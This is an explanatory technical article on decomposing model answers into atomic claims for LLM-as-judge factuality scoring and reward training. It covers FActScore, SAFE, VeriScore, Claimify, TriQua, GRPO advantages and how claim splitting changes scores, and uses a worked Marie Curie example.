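# Decomposing model outputs into claims for LLM-as-judge evaluation and reward training

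## How a language model judges an answer claim by claim

Language models write answers faster than people can check them, so developers often have a second model, called a judge, do the checking. A judge reads a question and an answer and returns a verdict, usually a score or a label. In claim-level judging, the judge breaks the answer into separate statements and checks each one against evidence, then a program adds up the results. Developers use the total to compare models on a benchmark, and as a reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to write answers that score well.

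Suppose someone asks a model who Marie Curie was, and it replies:

> Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, discovered polonium and radium with her husband Pierre. She won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and in Chemistry in 1911, becoming the first person to win two. She died in Paris in 1934.

The answer has one error. Curie did die in 1934, but in Passy, in the French Alps.

### Overall scores and what they miss

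In a pairwise comparison, a judge reads two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it scores one answer on its own. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes drawbacks of both methods. In pairwise comparison, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, and the order of the answers can affect the verdict. GPT-4 gave a consistent result only 65% of the time when two similar answers were swapped. Single-answer grading avoids both problems, but it may fail to separate two close answers, and its scores can drift when the judge model changes. Either method can also give the judge a trusted reference answer for comparison.

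GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time in that study, about as often as people agreed with each other. But matching human preferences is a different skill from spotting mistakes. On ten mathematics questions, each judged twice with the order of the answers swapped, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases. That fell to 6 when the prompt asked it to reason first, and to 3 when it had a reference solution.

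Those judges are long out of date, but newer ones still overlook local errors. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) took long reports written by research agents (models that search for sources and write up what they find) and planted one error at a known place in each. Two annotators confirmed that the error was there and that the original lacked it. A judge then scored both versions separately and passed if it scored the original higher. The best judge, GPT-5.3-Codex, passed on 47.5% of the report pairs. The test is strict because ties count as failures, but ties are the worry with overall scores. A judge might give the Curie answer, with eight correct facts and one wrong city, a 9 out of 10 and give a corrected version a 9 as well.

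With a rubric, judging the reports one chunk at a time raised Gemini 3.1 Pro from 32.5% to 56.9% and GPT-5.4 from 38.0% to 55.3%. Without a rubric, GPT-5.4 gained less than three points. A chunk is much larger than a single claim, so the result is better evidence for looking closely at parts of an answer than for any particular way of splitting it. Wang and colleagues also found that whole-report judging caught some failures better, such as a report drifting off its topic, where every chunk can look fine on its own.

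### The four steps

Claim-level judging takes the idea of close reading down to single statements. The first step is claim extraction, which turns the answer into a list. Split finely, the Curie answer has nine claims:

1. Marie Curie was born in Warsaw.
2. Marie Curie was born in 1867.
3. Marie Curie discovered polonium with her husband Pierre.
4. Marie Curie discovered radium with her husband Pierre.
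5. Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903.
6. Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911.
7. Marie Curie was the first person to win two Nobel Prizes.
8. Marie Curie died in Paris.
9. Marie Curie died in 1934.

The list of claims replaces "she" with a name because each claim has to make sense without the rest of the answer. The extraction prompt determines how finely to split the answer and what to leave out.

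The pipeline then gathers evidence for each claim. It may send the claim to a search engine, look it up in a fixed source such as Wikipedia, or use a document that the developer supplies. Without this evidence, a judge can miss errors even if it learned a great deal in training. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example. A user asked the average cost of adding a second floor to a house, and the system replied that its retrieved passages did not allow an answer. A judge given only this reply found no error in three separate runs. When it was also given the passages, it flagged the reply because one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

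They also measured the effect of providing the source text across three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17. They scored each judge by averaging the share of faulty items it flagged and the share of sound items it left unflagged, so guessing gives 0.5. On the LLM-AggreFact benchmark, the judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source text and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The weakest judge with the source scored far higher than the strongest one without it, so using a more expensive judge did not make up for withholding the source.

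In the third step, the judge gives each claim a support label. Common labels are supported, contradicted, and not enough information. Given a good biography, the judge labels claim 8 as contradicted and the other eight as supported. The last step, aggregation, turns the labels into a number, most simply by counting.

A single prompt can cover nearly all of this process when the evidence is already available. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) tests a prompt that instructs the judge to "break the candidate answer into atomic factual claims" and ground each one in the reference or context. The judge then returns lists of all claims, supported claims and unsupported claims, along with an overall verdict and a score from 1 to 5. Pipelines that check claims against the open web usually need separate calls, because they must extract the claims before they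 can search for evidence.

### From FActScore to VeriScore

The current form of the pipeline goes back to *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023). Earlier work had often judged whole sentences, but *FActScore* found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. The last sentence of the Curie answer also mixes them, giving the right year but the wrong city. A sentence-level check would fail that sentence and score the answer two out of three, while a check that requires a flawless answer would score it zero. *FActScore* instead counts "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information.

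Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people and paid annotators to split the texts into individual facts and check each one against Wikipedia. On average, Wikipedia supported 58.3% of the facts in ChatGPT's biographies and 71.5% in those from PerplexityAI, which could search the web. Errors became more frequent towards the end of a biography. Human checking cost $4 per text, so the researchers automated it with a retriever and a language model. The automated estimates came within two percentage points of the human scores.

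They chose biographies because the method rests on assumptions that biographies roughly meet: nobody disputes whether the source supports a fact, the source does not contradict itself, and all facts matter equally. The last assumption is doubtful even for Curie, since a wrong place of death would lower the score as much as a wrong Nobel Prize.

SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) extended the method beyond biographies and replaced Wikipedia with Google Search. It kept FActScore's extraction prompt almost unchanged but added two steps, one that rewrites vague references such as pronouns and one that drops claims irrelevant to the question. It also introduced a score that accounts for how much information an answer contains.

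Later that year Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, objected that both earlier methods tried to verify everything, including opinions, advice and figures of speech. VeriScore extracts only checkable claims. It also shows the extracting model the neighbouring sentences, so that the claims are complete and need no rewriting afterwards. In 360 comparisons, human raters preferred SAFE's list of claims only 26 times. This margin is not surprising, because the raters were told to choose the list with the least unverifiable content, which VeriScore was designed to remove.

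In VeriScore, Song and colleagues also merged the labels "contradicted" and "inconclusive" into one "unsupported" label. They did this because annotators who checked 320 claims against search results found 176 supported, only 9 contradicted, and the rest inconclusive. A low VeriScore can therefore mean that an answer is wrong or that the search engine returned little useful evidence.

### Precision, recall and F1@K

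Let T be the number of claims extracted from an answer and S the number the judge labels as supported. Factual precision is

P = S / T

For the Curie answer, P = 8/9, or 0.89. FActScore is the average of P over many prompts, excluding those the model declines to answer.

Precision has an obvious weakness, which Min and colleagues acknowledged: a model can raise it by writing less. The one-line answer "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" has a precision of 1. What it lacks is detail, and Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, call S itself the detail level. To reward detail up to a point, SAFE and VeriScore set a budget of K supported claims and define recall as the share of the budget that the answer fills:

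R_K = min(1, S / K)

F1@K then combines the two as a harmonic mean, which stays low if either part is low:

F1@K = 2 × P × R_K / (P + R_K)

An answer with no supported claims scores zero. With K = 20, the Curie answer has a recall of 0.40 and an F1@20 of 0.55, while the one-line answer scores 0.10. Changing only K, to 8, gives the same Curie answer a recall of 1.00 and raises its score to 0.94.

The choice of K matters a lot, and papers describe it differently. Song and colleagues use the median number of claims extracted from all models' answers in a domain. *FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formulas, also with the median number of extracted claims. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which runs VeriScore with GPT-5, gives K as the median number of supported claims. That median is lower whenever the typical answer contains errors, which makes full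 recall easier. This difference alone makes F1@K figures from different papers hard to compare.

The term "recall" also overstates what R_K measures. Recall usually means the share of relevant facts that an answer includes, so measuring it requires a list of those facts. R_K only counts supported statements, so when K is 8, any eight of them give full recall, whether or not they help the person who asked.

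### From a judge's score to a training signal

To train a model on these numbers, developers use the judge's score as a reward. A widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt, the model being trained, called the policy, samples several answers, which form a rollout group. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 per question. The judge scores each answer, and the algorithm computes the answer's advantage, which is how far its reward lies above or below the group's mean. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and a separate penalty keeps the policy from drifting too far from a reference model.

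The original GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of how spread out they are:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, proposed a variant without the division, which they named Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right":

advantage = reward − group mean

A small rollout group has four answers about Curie, with factual precision as the reward. The first is the answer above. The second gives Passy as the place of death and is otherwise the same. The third wrongly gives Paris and has one more mistake, and the fourth gives Paris and has two more. The mean reward is 0.83 and the standard deviation is 0.12.

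| Answer | Supported claims | Reward | Advantage, Dr. GRPO | Advantage, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says Paris | 8 of 9 | 0.89 | +0.06 | +0.45 |
| Says Passy | 9 of 9 | 1.00 | +0.17 | +1.34 |
| Paris and one more error | 7 of 9 | 0.78 | −0.06 | −0.45 |
| Paris and two more errors | 6 of 9 | 0.67 | −0.17 | −1.34 |

If the four rewards for another prompt are 0.85, 0.84, 0.83 and 0.82, the answers are almost equally good, and random errors by the judge could easily account for the gaps. Dr. GRPO gives the best answer an advantage of 0.015. GRPO gives it 1.34, the same as the flawless Curie answer, because dividing by the standard deviation gives every group the same spread. With a noisy judge, that can turn labelling mistakes into strong training signals. If all four rewards are equal, the advantages are zero and the policy gets no signal about which answer to prefer. *RePO* (2025) points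 out this limitation.

Liu and colleagues object to dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards because it gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard, where nearly all answers earn the same reward. However, the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that rare successes on hard questions may be what a model should learn from, and that dropping the division gives them less weight. With a right-or-wrong reward and one right answer out of eight, that answer gets an advantage of 2.65 with the division and 0.88 without it.

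Dr. GRPO also removes the division by each answer's length. That division penalizes a long bad answer less per token (a word or piece of a word) than a short bad one, so training favors long wrong answers over short ones. This matters for claim-level rewards because they usually apply to long answers. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, follow Dr. GRPO when they train a model on counts of supported claims. They first had to speed up the judge because the pipeline runs on every answer in every group. The original VeriScore code took about two minutes per answer, and running its steps in parallel cut that to under five seconds.

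The policy is limited in what it can learn from the nine separate labels, because aggregation reduces them to one number and both versions of the algorithm give every token of an answer the same advantage. In the table, the answer that says Paris is slightly better than average, so training makes all of it more likely, including the word "Paris". The policy learns to prefer Passy only because the answer with Passy has a larger advantage.

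## What counts as a claim and how a prompt extracts it

The nine claims about Marie Curie are one way to split that answer. An extractor (the model that extracts the claims) could have kept "born in Warsaw in 1867" as one claim, written "She died in Paris" without a name, or left out the Nobel Prizes. These choices determine what the judge checks, so they can change the score even when the answer stays the same.

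### Properties of a good claim

Researchers commonly look for four properties in each claim and one in the list as a whole.

| Property | What it requires | An extraction that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable | Evidence could show the claim to be true or false | "Marie Curie's life is an inspiration" |
| Entailed | If the answer is true, the claim must be true | "Marie Curie died in Passy" |
| Decontextualized | The claim makes sense alone and keeps its original meaning | "She died in 1934" |
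| Atomic | The claim contains one piece of information | "Marie Curie died in Paris in 1934" |
| Coverage (whole list) | The list includes everything checkable in the answer | A list without the place of death |

Entailment depends on what the answer says, whether or not it is true. If an answer says that Marie Curie died in Paris, the extractor should output that claim, even though she actually died in Passy. An extractor might use its own knowledge to change the place to Passy without being asked. That would be a bad extraction because the answer doesn't say it, and the judge would then score the flawed answer nine out of nine. Huang (2025), in *DecMetrics*, describes the same problem with an actor's wrong birth date.

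Decontextualization is harder to recognize. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, give the example of a podcast about electric vehicles, where the host's free-market views clash with John Smith's support for regulation. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" seems complete by itself. But a search might find that Smith opposes regulating AI or healthcare, and the judge would then reject a claim whose source sentence was correct. Missing context can also be harmless, as in a claim that "the court" halted the Florida recount in Bush's election, because only one court fits.

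Metropolitansky and Larson therefore test decontextualization by its effect on the verdict. A model writes the fullest version of the extracted claim that the context allows, a search gathers evidence for both versions, and a judge checks each one. The extracted claim fails the test if the two verdicts differ, or if the judge accepts it on evidence that does not support the full version. For instance, the judge might accept "Miller has been described as an architect" because of a building designer named John Miller, when the original sentence called Stephen Miller the architect of an immigration policy.

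They also measure coverage at two levels, the sentence and the single element. For the sentence "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes", one extractor returns two claims, that the flag is iconic and that it has numerous stars and stripes. Another returns the two numbers. The two extractors score the same at the sentence level, because both recognized that the sentence contains a fact. The first scores lower at the element level, because it kept an opinion and dropped both numbers.

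### Where to stop splitting

Metropolitansky and Larson leave atomicity out of their framework because there is no clear point at which to stop splitting claims. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" splits naturally into one claim per state. But those claims can be split again, into "some state has banned plastic bags", "California has banned something" and even "California exists". They add that earlier studies found no consistent benefit from atomic claims in fact-checking (discussed in a later section).

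Endless splitting also distorts the score. "Marie Curie was born" and "Marie Curie died" both follow from the Curie answer. Adding them to the list of claims raises factual precision from 8/9 (0.89) to 10/11 (0.91), although the answer has not improved.

Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, argue for small claims because they allow partial credit and show which part of a sentence is wrong. They also propose that each claim state one property of an individual or one relation between two individuals. Existence does not count as a property, so "California exists" is left out. They take this limit from Bertrand Russell's logical atomism and from neo-Davidsonian semantics, a theory that breaks the meaning of a sentence into simple statements about events and things. The limit is still loose, and they note as a gap that no extractor they tested produced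 "Alfred Hitchcock passed away" without a date or place.

Other definitions, such as that of an indivisible claim in Zhang, Fan and colleagues' *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024), stop where a further split would lose meaning. Song and colleagues give the example that the impeachment of Andrew Johnson set a precedent that impeachment is for serious misconduct and not for political disagreements. The sentence is long, but no part of it makes the same point alone. The rating guide in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) covers both splitting too far and not splitting far enough. Raters mark a fact as incomplete if it lacks information needed to interpret it, and as compound if it contains several claims beyond any necessary context.

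A workable test for a judge is whether a claim could fail while every other claim on the list passes. "Marie Curie died in Paris" meets this test and is the only claim that fails in the example. "Marie Curie died" does not meet it, because it can't fail if "Marie Curie died in 1934" passes. With this test, an extractor can separate dates from places and leave out claims that only pad the list.

### The extraction prompt, line by line

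Published extraction prompts run from a few lines to several pages. This invented one combines rules that recur in them:

> Extract the checkable factual claims from the marked sentence. Skip opinions, advice and remarks about missing information. Replace pronouns with names, using the question and the neighbouring sentences. Split a list if its items could be right or wrong separately. Keep dates, places, conditions, negations and words such as "may". Do not correct mistakes. If there is nothing to check, write "No verifiable claim."

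The rule about what content to skip has the largest effect on how many claims a prompt extracts. VeriScore's prompt excludes stories, personal experiences, hypotheticals, opinions, suggestions and instructions. Song and colleagues found that the prompt extracted 0.03 claims per sentence from GPT-4's creative stories and 2.31 from its continuations of non-fiction books, so the rule separates fiction from fact.

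Claimify, the extractor that Metropolitansky and Larson built, also skips sentences that only introduce or summarize others. It keeps the checkable part of a sentence that is mostly praise, so "John, the CEO of Company X, is a notable example of effective leadership" becomes "John is the CEO of Company X". Its prompt tells the model to ignore whether a statement is true or relevant to the question, so a true but unhelpful remark still produces claims.

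Skipping remarks about missing information is riskier. In Kumar and colleagues' house-extension example, the model wrongly replied that the retrieved passages did not allow an answer. Claimify's prompt treats such statements as having nothing to check, so a claim-level judge would receive an empty list and could not flag the error. Developers need a separate check to catch false refusals.

VeriScore has the model extract claims only from a marked sentence. It also shows the model up to three sentences before that sentence and one after, preceded by the question if there is one. The model uses this context to resolve pronouns and fill in missing names, times and places.

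Claimify is more cautious about ambiguity. It also works sentence by sentence, but divides the job into three stages, each with its own prompt:

1. Selection decides whether the sentence contains anything checkable and removes the rest.
2. Disambiguation looks for words with an unclear referent and for grammar that allows several readings.
3. Decomposition turns the clarified sentence into separate claims.

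In the second stage, the model judges whether a group of readers would probably agree on one reading of the sentence. For example, a sentence that credits AI with advances in renewable energy and farming at two companies could mean both advances at both companies or one at each. If the context does not settle which is meant, Claimify drops the whole sentence, including any clear parts. This avoids attributing a claim to the answer that it may not have made, but it leaves the clear parts unchecked. When the context supplies a missing detail, Claimify can add it in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]", so readers can see what the extractor inferred.

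Prompts differ most visibly in how they handle lists. Claimify prompts the model for the simplest possible units. In one of its worked examples, a sentence about two people discussing how mentorship and networking can lead to promotions and raises becomes more than ten claims. *Towards Query-Agnostic RAG Evaluation via Query Coverage and Claim Verifiability* (2026) prompts for facts that are "granular but not oversegmented" and keeps several objects of the same verb in one fact, so the discovery of polonium and radium would stay one fact. A middle course is to split a list only if each part is a distinct claim that a judge can check separately. "Marie and Pierre Curie married in 1895" should stay whole, because splitting it into one claim per person would lose the fact that they married each other.

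A claim may also be true only for a particular date or place. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." The claim "France has a population of 64.5 million" omits the year and the exclusion, so a judge might check it against the wrong figure. VeriScore keeps the sentence as one claim, but then a wrong year makes the whole claim fail.

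TriQua stores the core of the statement as a triple of subject, relation and object, and attaches the details as qualifiers:

- triple: France, has population of, 64.5 million
- qualifier: time, 2026
- qualifier: excludes, overseas departments

The search and the judge both receive the triple with its qualifiers, so the context stays available. If the fact is unsupported, the judge also marks which component is wrong. The triple counts as one fact unit, and so does each qualifier, so if only the year is wrong, this sentence scores two out of three instead of zero.

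Telling the extractor not to correct mistakes helps ensure that the output entails each claim. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses a prompt that requires the model to copy each claim as written, "even if it appears implausible, incorrect, or contradictory", and forbids outside knowledge. The prompt also forbids rephrasing, which is hard to reconcile with its requirement for standalone sentences, since "She died in Paris" has to change to stand alone. A better rule would let the extractor replace references such as "she" but change nothing else. The prompt also limits the list to four claims per sentence and ten in total. Ten is enough for the Curie answer, but the same limit applies to a 20-sentence answer, so much of it could go unchecked.

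The worked examples in a prompt may affect the extracted claims more than any of these instructions. When Wanner and colleagues (2024) gave a model two differently worded instructions with the same examples, it produced similar lists of claims. When they kept the examples' source sentences but split them more finely by hand, the lists grew much longer. Newer models may follow written rules more closely, but it is still sensible to include an example of every rule that matters.

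### Conditions, quotations and negations

Biographies are easy to split because most of their sentences state plain facts. Medical advice is harder. Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025), in *MedScore*, studied answers to patients' questions and sorted the errors of extractors into seven types:

- **Unverifiable:** no outside source could confirm the claim, as with "I spoke to your doctor".
- **Hallucinated:** the claim adds to the sentence or distorts it.
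- **Incomplete:** the claim has lost a condition or modifier.
- **Incorrectly structured:** the claim is a command, or sits inside a phrase such as "they said".
- **Context-dependent:** the claim needs the surrounding text to make sense.
- **Redundant:** the claim repeats another with small changes.
- **Omitted:** the list leaves out important information.

In one example, the original sentence was that if the tests are rare or uncommon, the doctor may recommend a specialist who knows them better. FActScore's prompt, run with GPT-4o-mini, extracted "The tests are rare", "The tests are uncommon" and "They may recommend that you see a specialist". The first two claims present the condition as fact, and the third leaves it out.

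MedScore's prompt includes a better split of this sentence as an example. The first claim is "If the tests are rare or uncommon, seeing a specialist is helpful", which keeps the condition and can be checked against medical literature. But the original said that a doctor *may recommend* a specialist, which is weaker than saying that seeing one *is helpful*. MedScore deliberately rewrites advice as statements so that a judge can check it. This gives up strict entailment, so a judge might reject a claim that is stronger than what the answer said.

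A similar choice is whether to keep the speaker when a sentence reports what someone said. From a sentence about the basketball player Kevin Garnett, VeriScore extracts only that Garnett said "you can't get your youth back", and does not check whether the statement itself is true. Claimify and TriQua also keep the speaker. MedScore instead removes phrases such as "your doctor suggests" so that it checks the advice itself.

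Suppose the Curie answer had said, "A newspaper reported that Curie died in Paris." That claim could be true even though the place is wrong. If the extractor keeps the attribution, false information could pass the check, but if it drops the attribution, the answer would be penalized for a statement it only reported. For quotations in history or journalism, the attribution is usually the point. For medical advice, a patient may act on the content no matter who said it, so MedScore's choice is reasonable there.

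The systems also treat hedged statements differently. Claimify's prompt lists "AI could lead to advancements in healthcare" as a sentence with nothing to check. TriQua keeps words such as "can" and "may" inside the relation, and MedScore extracts the claim that anabolic steroids "may" have positive effects on bone health. Removing "may" would make that claim stronger than the answer, but keeping it makes the claim hard to disprove, because almost any positive finding would support it.

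Negation needs the most care because mishandling it can turn a true sentence into a false claim. TriQua's prompt requires "not" to stay inside the triple rather than move into a qualifier. If "never" became a qualifier in the true sentence "Marie Curie was never elected to the French Academy of Sciences," the triple would state that she was elected, and the judge could mark it wrong. Splitting a negated sentence can also make it false. "No one before Marie Curie had won both the Physics and the Chemistry prize" is true, but a rule that splits at every "and" would produce the false claim "No one before Marie Curie had won the Physics prize."

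### How the split changes the score

A coarse extractor might return six claims for the Curie answer. It would keep the place and year of birth together, both elements together, and the place and year of death together. The claim about her death fails because of "Paris", and the other five pass. The coarse split gives 5/6, or 0.83, compared with 8/9, or 0.89, for the fine split. One reasonable TriQua extraction has seven triples, one of them wrong, and five distinct qualifiers.

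| How the answer is split | Units | Supported | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Coarse claims | 6 | 5 | 0.83 |
| Fine claims | 9 | 8 | 0.89 |
| TriQua fact units | 12 | 11 | 0.92 |

The gap widens if the score also rewards detail. With K fixed at 8, F1@K is 0.94 for the fine split and 0.71 for the coarse one, because the coarse list has only five supported claims.

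Finer splitting can also lower the score. Suppose the answer gave the right place of death but called Pierre her brother. The coarse list would contain one false claim, about the discoveries, and score 5/6 again. The fine list would contain the mistake twice, in the polonium claim and the radium claim, and score 7/9, or 0.78. TriQua counts a repeated qualifier once, so its score would stay at 11/12.

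Real extractors produce differences of this kind. Huang and colleagues scored the same 300 medical answers with three extractors, checking the claims against the same medical texts. Average factual precision was 45% with FActScore's extractor, 63% with MedScore's and 65% with VeriScore's. The comparison is slightly uneven because they left out answers from which an extractor extracted no claims, and VeriScore's extracted none from 44 answers. But FActScore's and MedScore's extractors produced claims for every answer, and their averages still differ by 18 percentage points.

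Partial credit can bring the automatic score closer to a human one. Liu and colleagues compared TriQua's scores with human scores for 157 biographies by ChatGPT. With their main model, the two scores differed by 0.082 on average. The difference rose to 0.092 when they kept the same extracted facts but scored each triple and its qualifiers as a single claim. This is weaker evidence for small units than it appears, because the human scores were themselves shares of supported atomic facts.

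Scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same extractor. In training, the split also determines how much fixing a mistake raises the reward. Changing "Paris" to "Passy" in the Curie example raises the reward by 0.11 with fine claims and by 0.17 with coarse ones. If the extractor splits two answers to the same prompt differently, their rewards can differ for reasons unrelated to accuracy. A later section covers how often repeated extraction gives different lists of claims.

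### Measuring extraction quality

DecompScore, an early measure from Wanner and colleagues, is the average number of claims per text that the source sentence supports. Their own fine-grained examples gave 42.3 supported claims per biography, FActScore's prompt gave about 32, and the coarsest prompt gave 20.0. They also recommend deleting any claim that the source sentence does not support before passing the rest to the judge. Doing so usually raised the factuality score, so the extractor had introduced some of the errors counted against the answers.

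As Huang points out, an extractor can raise a count of supported claims by paraphrasing the same fact. DecMetrics uses three measures instead. Completeness is the probability, according to a trained classifier, that the claims taken together support the original text. Correctness is the share of claims that the text entails. Semantic entropy measures variety. It puts claims into one cluster if either entails the other, and then calculates

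semantic entropy = −Σ p(C) × log p(C)

where p(C) is the share of claims in cluster C. The nine Curie claims form nine clusters and score 2.20 with natural logarithms. Adding "Marie Curie died" lowers this to 1.97, because the new claim joins both claims about her death in one cluster. The measure thus penalizes padding. However, it also rises when the claims are varied nonsense. Llama-3.2-3B had by far the highest entropy of the models Huang tested, at 2.62, but only 11% of its claims were correct.

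Huang also used the sum of the three measures as a reward for training small extractors. The largest, with 0.78 billion parameters, reached 99.0% correctness and 93.7% completeness, compared with 94.8% and 95.7% for the much larger Qwen3-32B. The reward contributed little, since the same model scored almost the same after ordinary supervised training. The test was also easy, because its texts averaged only about 1.5 claims.

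Comparing a model's list of claims with a human-written one is less informative, because two good lists can word the same facts differently. Zhang and colleagues had annotators write 4,956 claims for 500 Chinese answers. Even a model fine-tuned on 350 of those answers had an F1 score of 41% when they required exact matches, and about 66% when they accepted close paraphrases.

Metropolitansky and Larson made the most detailed comparison, using GPT-4o to run four extractors on 396 Microsoft Copilot answers. DnD, an earlier method, splits text into claims and decontextualizes them in one prompt.

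| Extractor | Claims entailed | Checkable elements included | Included elements that were checkable | Passed the decontextualization test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 96.7% | 80.6% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 98.6% | 78.3% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 81.7% | 78.2% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 81.2% | 78.4% |

VeriScore's claims are accurate, but they leave out almost half of the checkable information. SAFE and DnD include more of it, but also much that can't be checked. Claimify best balances including checkable information with leaving out the rest. It leads in decontextualization by only about two points, a small gain for an extra stage devoted to ambiguity. Metropolitansky and Larson designed both Claimify and the test, and they used one dataset, so the ranking could differ on other text.

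The medical answers show the same trade-off. Huang and colleagues checked three answers by hand and found that 14 of FActScore's 75 claims were valid, compared with 28 of MedScore's 39 and 9 of VeriScore's 10. VeriScore had the highest share of valid claims, but MedScore extracted about three times as many valid claims. Three answers are too few to estimate these rates precisely.

Adding context to a claim can also mean that the source no longer entails it. On 200 long answers by GPT-4, Liu and colleagues found that the source text entailed 98.5% of TriQua's facts and 97.0% of VeriScore's. VeriScore did better on decontextualization, with 98.0% against 95.4%, but when Liu and colleagues read its claims, they found that it sometimes added context missing from the source. A second judge model ranked the two systems the same way on both measures. Plain triples without qualifiers did worse than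 either system, with 92.9% for entailment and 91.3% for decontextualization. On biographies, however, entailment was above 99% for all three methods.

Scores fall much further on less orderly text. *Peerify* (2026) tested extractors on scientific peer reviews, which are full of references to "the method" or "Figure 1". Three of them, Fenice, Gemma and Qwen3-4b, scored between 0.31 and 0.45 for atomicity and between 0.33 and 0.52 for decontextualization, on a scale where 1 is perfect. An extractor that works well on biographies therefore needs to be tested again on the kind of answers it will split.

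## When splitting helps the checker and when it adds errors

A list of claims is useful for judging only if the checker, the model that labels each claim, makes fewer mistakes with it than with the original text. Splitting can help because, as *CREDENCE* (2026) explains, strong evidence for two parts of a statement can outweigh a contradiction in the third. For example, a checker might accept "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867 and died in Paris" because a biography confirms both details of her birth. Splitting lets the checker judge the false claim, "Marie Curie died in Paris", separately from those details.

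The benefit is easiest to measure when splitting can't change the meaning. *Optimizing Query Decomposition for Reliable Validation* (Zhang, Roy and Yang, 2026) studies database queries that language models wrote from users' questions. Its system, DecoVal, divides a query into blocks that provably recombine into the original. Twenty students each checked one whole query and one divided query. They caught 36% of the errors in the whole queries and 91% in the divided ones. Dividing the queries also raised the share of errors that three language models caught, by 7.0 to 16.9 percentage points.

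Splitting prose into claims can introduce errors. In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) examined cases in which a checker judged a whole text correctly but got it wrong after splitting. They found four kinds of error: lost information, vague references, excessive splitting and altered meaning. The lost information can be a link between facts, such as a cause or a contrast. These four kinds overlap with the seven in MedScore.

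Splitting a sentence can hide an error in how its facts are connected. Suppose an answer said that Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics for discovering polonium and radium. That is false, because those discoveries earned her the Chemistry prize. But an extractor could split the sentence into "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics" and "Marie Curie discovered polonium and radium", and a checker would correctly accept both.

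### How errors add up

Splitting also gives the checker more chances to make a mistake. Suppose it accepts a true claim 95% of the time and its errors are independent. If the Curie answer gave Passy as the place of death, all nine claims would be true, and the chance that the checker accepts every one is

0.95⁹ = 0.63

If one rejected claim is enough to fail an answer, this flawless answer fails 37% of the time. Longer answers do worse:

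| Accuracy on each true claim | All 9 accepted | All 30 accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 63% | 21% |
| 96% | 69% | 29% |
| 99% | 91% | 74% |

These accuracies are realistic. *FineVerify* (2026) splits a search question into requirements and checks a candidate answer against each one. Human reviewers agreed with 114 of GPT-5-mini's 118 judgments and 142 of Gemini 3 Flash's 148, or about 96% for both.

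The all-or-nothing rule often rejects good answers but rarely accepts bad ones. If the checker is also 95% accurate on false claims, it accepts the original Curie answer only when it misses "Paris" and passes the other eight claims, which happens about 3% of the time. Factual precision penalizes good answers less, since the flawless answer would score 0.95 on average. But random checker errors would typically move a nine-claim answer's score by about 0.07, not far below the 0.11 gained by correcting "Paris".

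Independence is a strong assumption, because claims from one answer often depend on the same evidence. If a single search result decided all nine labels, the checker would accept all nine true claims 95% of the time and reject all nine the other 5%. If the claims fell into three groups that each depended on one page, it would accept them all 86% of the time (0.95³). When errors are correlated, the all-or-nothing rule therefore rejects fewer correct answers than the simple calculation suggests. The correlation leaves average precision at 0.95 but makes precision vary more from one answer to the next.

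Correlated errors are also harder to remove by checking again. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts reviewed 100 claims that an automatic checker had accepted and found five wrong. Two of the five, from different answers, made the same mistake of giving a heart-rate threshold as 175 beats per minute when the guideline gives 170. A second judge had disputed four of the five wrong claims, so a different model can catch errors the first one misses. After adjusting for how they had sampled the claims, the researchers estimated that 3.2% of all accepted claims were wrong (95% interval 0.7% to 6.7%).

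### Weak and strong checkers

Hu and colleagues tested whether splitting improves the final verdict on a text. They used three extraction prompts, from FActScore, VeriScore and WiCE (a dataset of claims from Wikipedia). The checkers were AlignScore (the weakest), MiniCheck (a 7-billion-parameter model trained for fact-checking) and GPT-4o-mini. A text passed if the harmonic mean of its claims' scores was above 0.5, which is less strict than requiring every claim to pass. The table gives balanced accuracy on WiCE and on FELM, a set of ChatGPT answers. Balanced accuracy weights supported and unsupported texts equally, so guessing scores 50.

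| Texts | Checker | Not split | VeriScore prompt | WiCE prompt | FActScore prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE | AlignScore | 54.8 | 52.2 | 56.3 | 56.9 |
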